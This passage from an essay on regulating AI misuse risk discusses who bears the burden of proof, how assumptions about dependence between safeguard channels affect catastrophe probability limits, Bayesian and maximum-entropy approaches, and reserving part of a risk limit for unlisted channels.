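The third premise is about responsibility, which mathematics can't settle. The people who might be harmed did not choose the risk, and a developer knows more than they do about its safeguards, including whether one failure could disable several of them. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the AI Code of Practice already contains a similar premise. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with a less advanced method.

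But a developer may be unable to obtain the evidence. Police and intelligence agencies probably know more about whether criminals switch between channels, and nobody has a long enough record of catastrophes. Without the evidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the regulator should admit that assigning that burden is a policy choice.

A related objection is that strict limits mean losing some benefits. A delayed model might have found software flaws before criminals did, or helped to develop a vaccine. Koessler and colleagues list three judgements that go into setting an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how to account for the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty.

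A system's benefits are a good reason to choose a higher risk limit, but not to choose a favourable assumption about dependence. If the benefits justify a 3% risk, the regulator should set the limit at 3%, where everyone can see and dispute it. If the regulator instead set a 1% limit and allowed an assumption that makes 3% look like 1%, it would accept the same risk without anyone having to defend it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk limits can encourage artificially low estimates, and letting companies choose the dependence assumption would give them another way to produce such estimates.

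The default will still sometimes block a system that meets the limit if the true risk is well below the ceiling. One response is to set two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI misuse, a system whose ceiling is below the lower limit could be released without further argument, and a ceiling between the two could lead to an open weighing of benefits.

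### Choosing one joint distribution

Another option is to pick the joint distribution that assumes the least. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution that the known facts allow. If only the marginals are known, that distribution makes the channels independent. The resulting probability of at least two catastrophes is far below the ceiling, but the principle is not evidence that the lower figure is right, because independence is a claim about the world even when an analyst adopts it out of ignorance.

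A Bayesian would instead give each possible joint distribution a weight and take the average. Suppose an analyst thinks that the three channels have an 80% chance of being independent and a 20% chance of having perfect positive dependence. The probability of at least two catastrophes is then

0.8 × 0.035% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.23%,

more than six times the figure for independence. The weights largely determine the answer, and a few quiet years would barely change them.

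This average is a sensible guide for a person making their own decision. It is less suitable for a limit that one party imposes on another, because the developer and the public may choose different weights, and the developer has an interest in giving perfect positive dependence a low one. It is more useful to start from the limit and calculate the weight at which the average exceeds it. If the limit for at least two catastrophes is 0.1%, that weight is about 7%. Whether the developer can justify being more than 93% sure of independence is easier to debate than a single estimate of risk.

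A Bayesian who cares only about expected harm can ignore the dispute over the default, because expected total harm is the sum of the channels' expected harms, whatever their dependence. The default matters to people who want a separate limit on disasters, either because they consider one loss of 1,000 lives worse than 1,000 separate deaths or because a society might not recover from such a loss.

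### Channels that nobody listed

The ceiling covers only the listed channels. Murray and colleagues note that there are too many possible risks to model every scenario, yet the models must cover enough of them to support release decisions. If ten listed channels use up the entire 1% limit, any risk from an eleventh breaks the limit.

Unlike the other objections, this one suggests that the worst-case figure is too low, so it casts doubt on the name "worst case" but doesn't support using a smaller number.

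The simplest way to account for unlisted channels is to reserve part of the limit for them. A company might allot 0.8% to the listed channels and keep 0.2% for everything else. The union bound then covers all channels, provided the probability of harm from the unlisted ones together is at most 0.2%. Nobody can prove that this condition holds, just as the British regulators could not prove that every aircraft would have at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

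Incident records can be used to check roughly whether the reserve for unlisted channels is large enough. Suppose a quarter of recorded misuse incidents fit none of the listed channels. If those incidents are as likely to become catastrophes as the rest, a 0.8% risk from listed channels implies a total of 0.8% / 0.75 = 1.07%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the reserve is too small, and the listed channels would have to stay within 0.75%. However, small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, and attackers have a reason to move to unlisted channels, which are the least likely to have safeguards. A reserve based on past incidents should therefore probably grow as safeguards in the listed channels improve.
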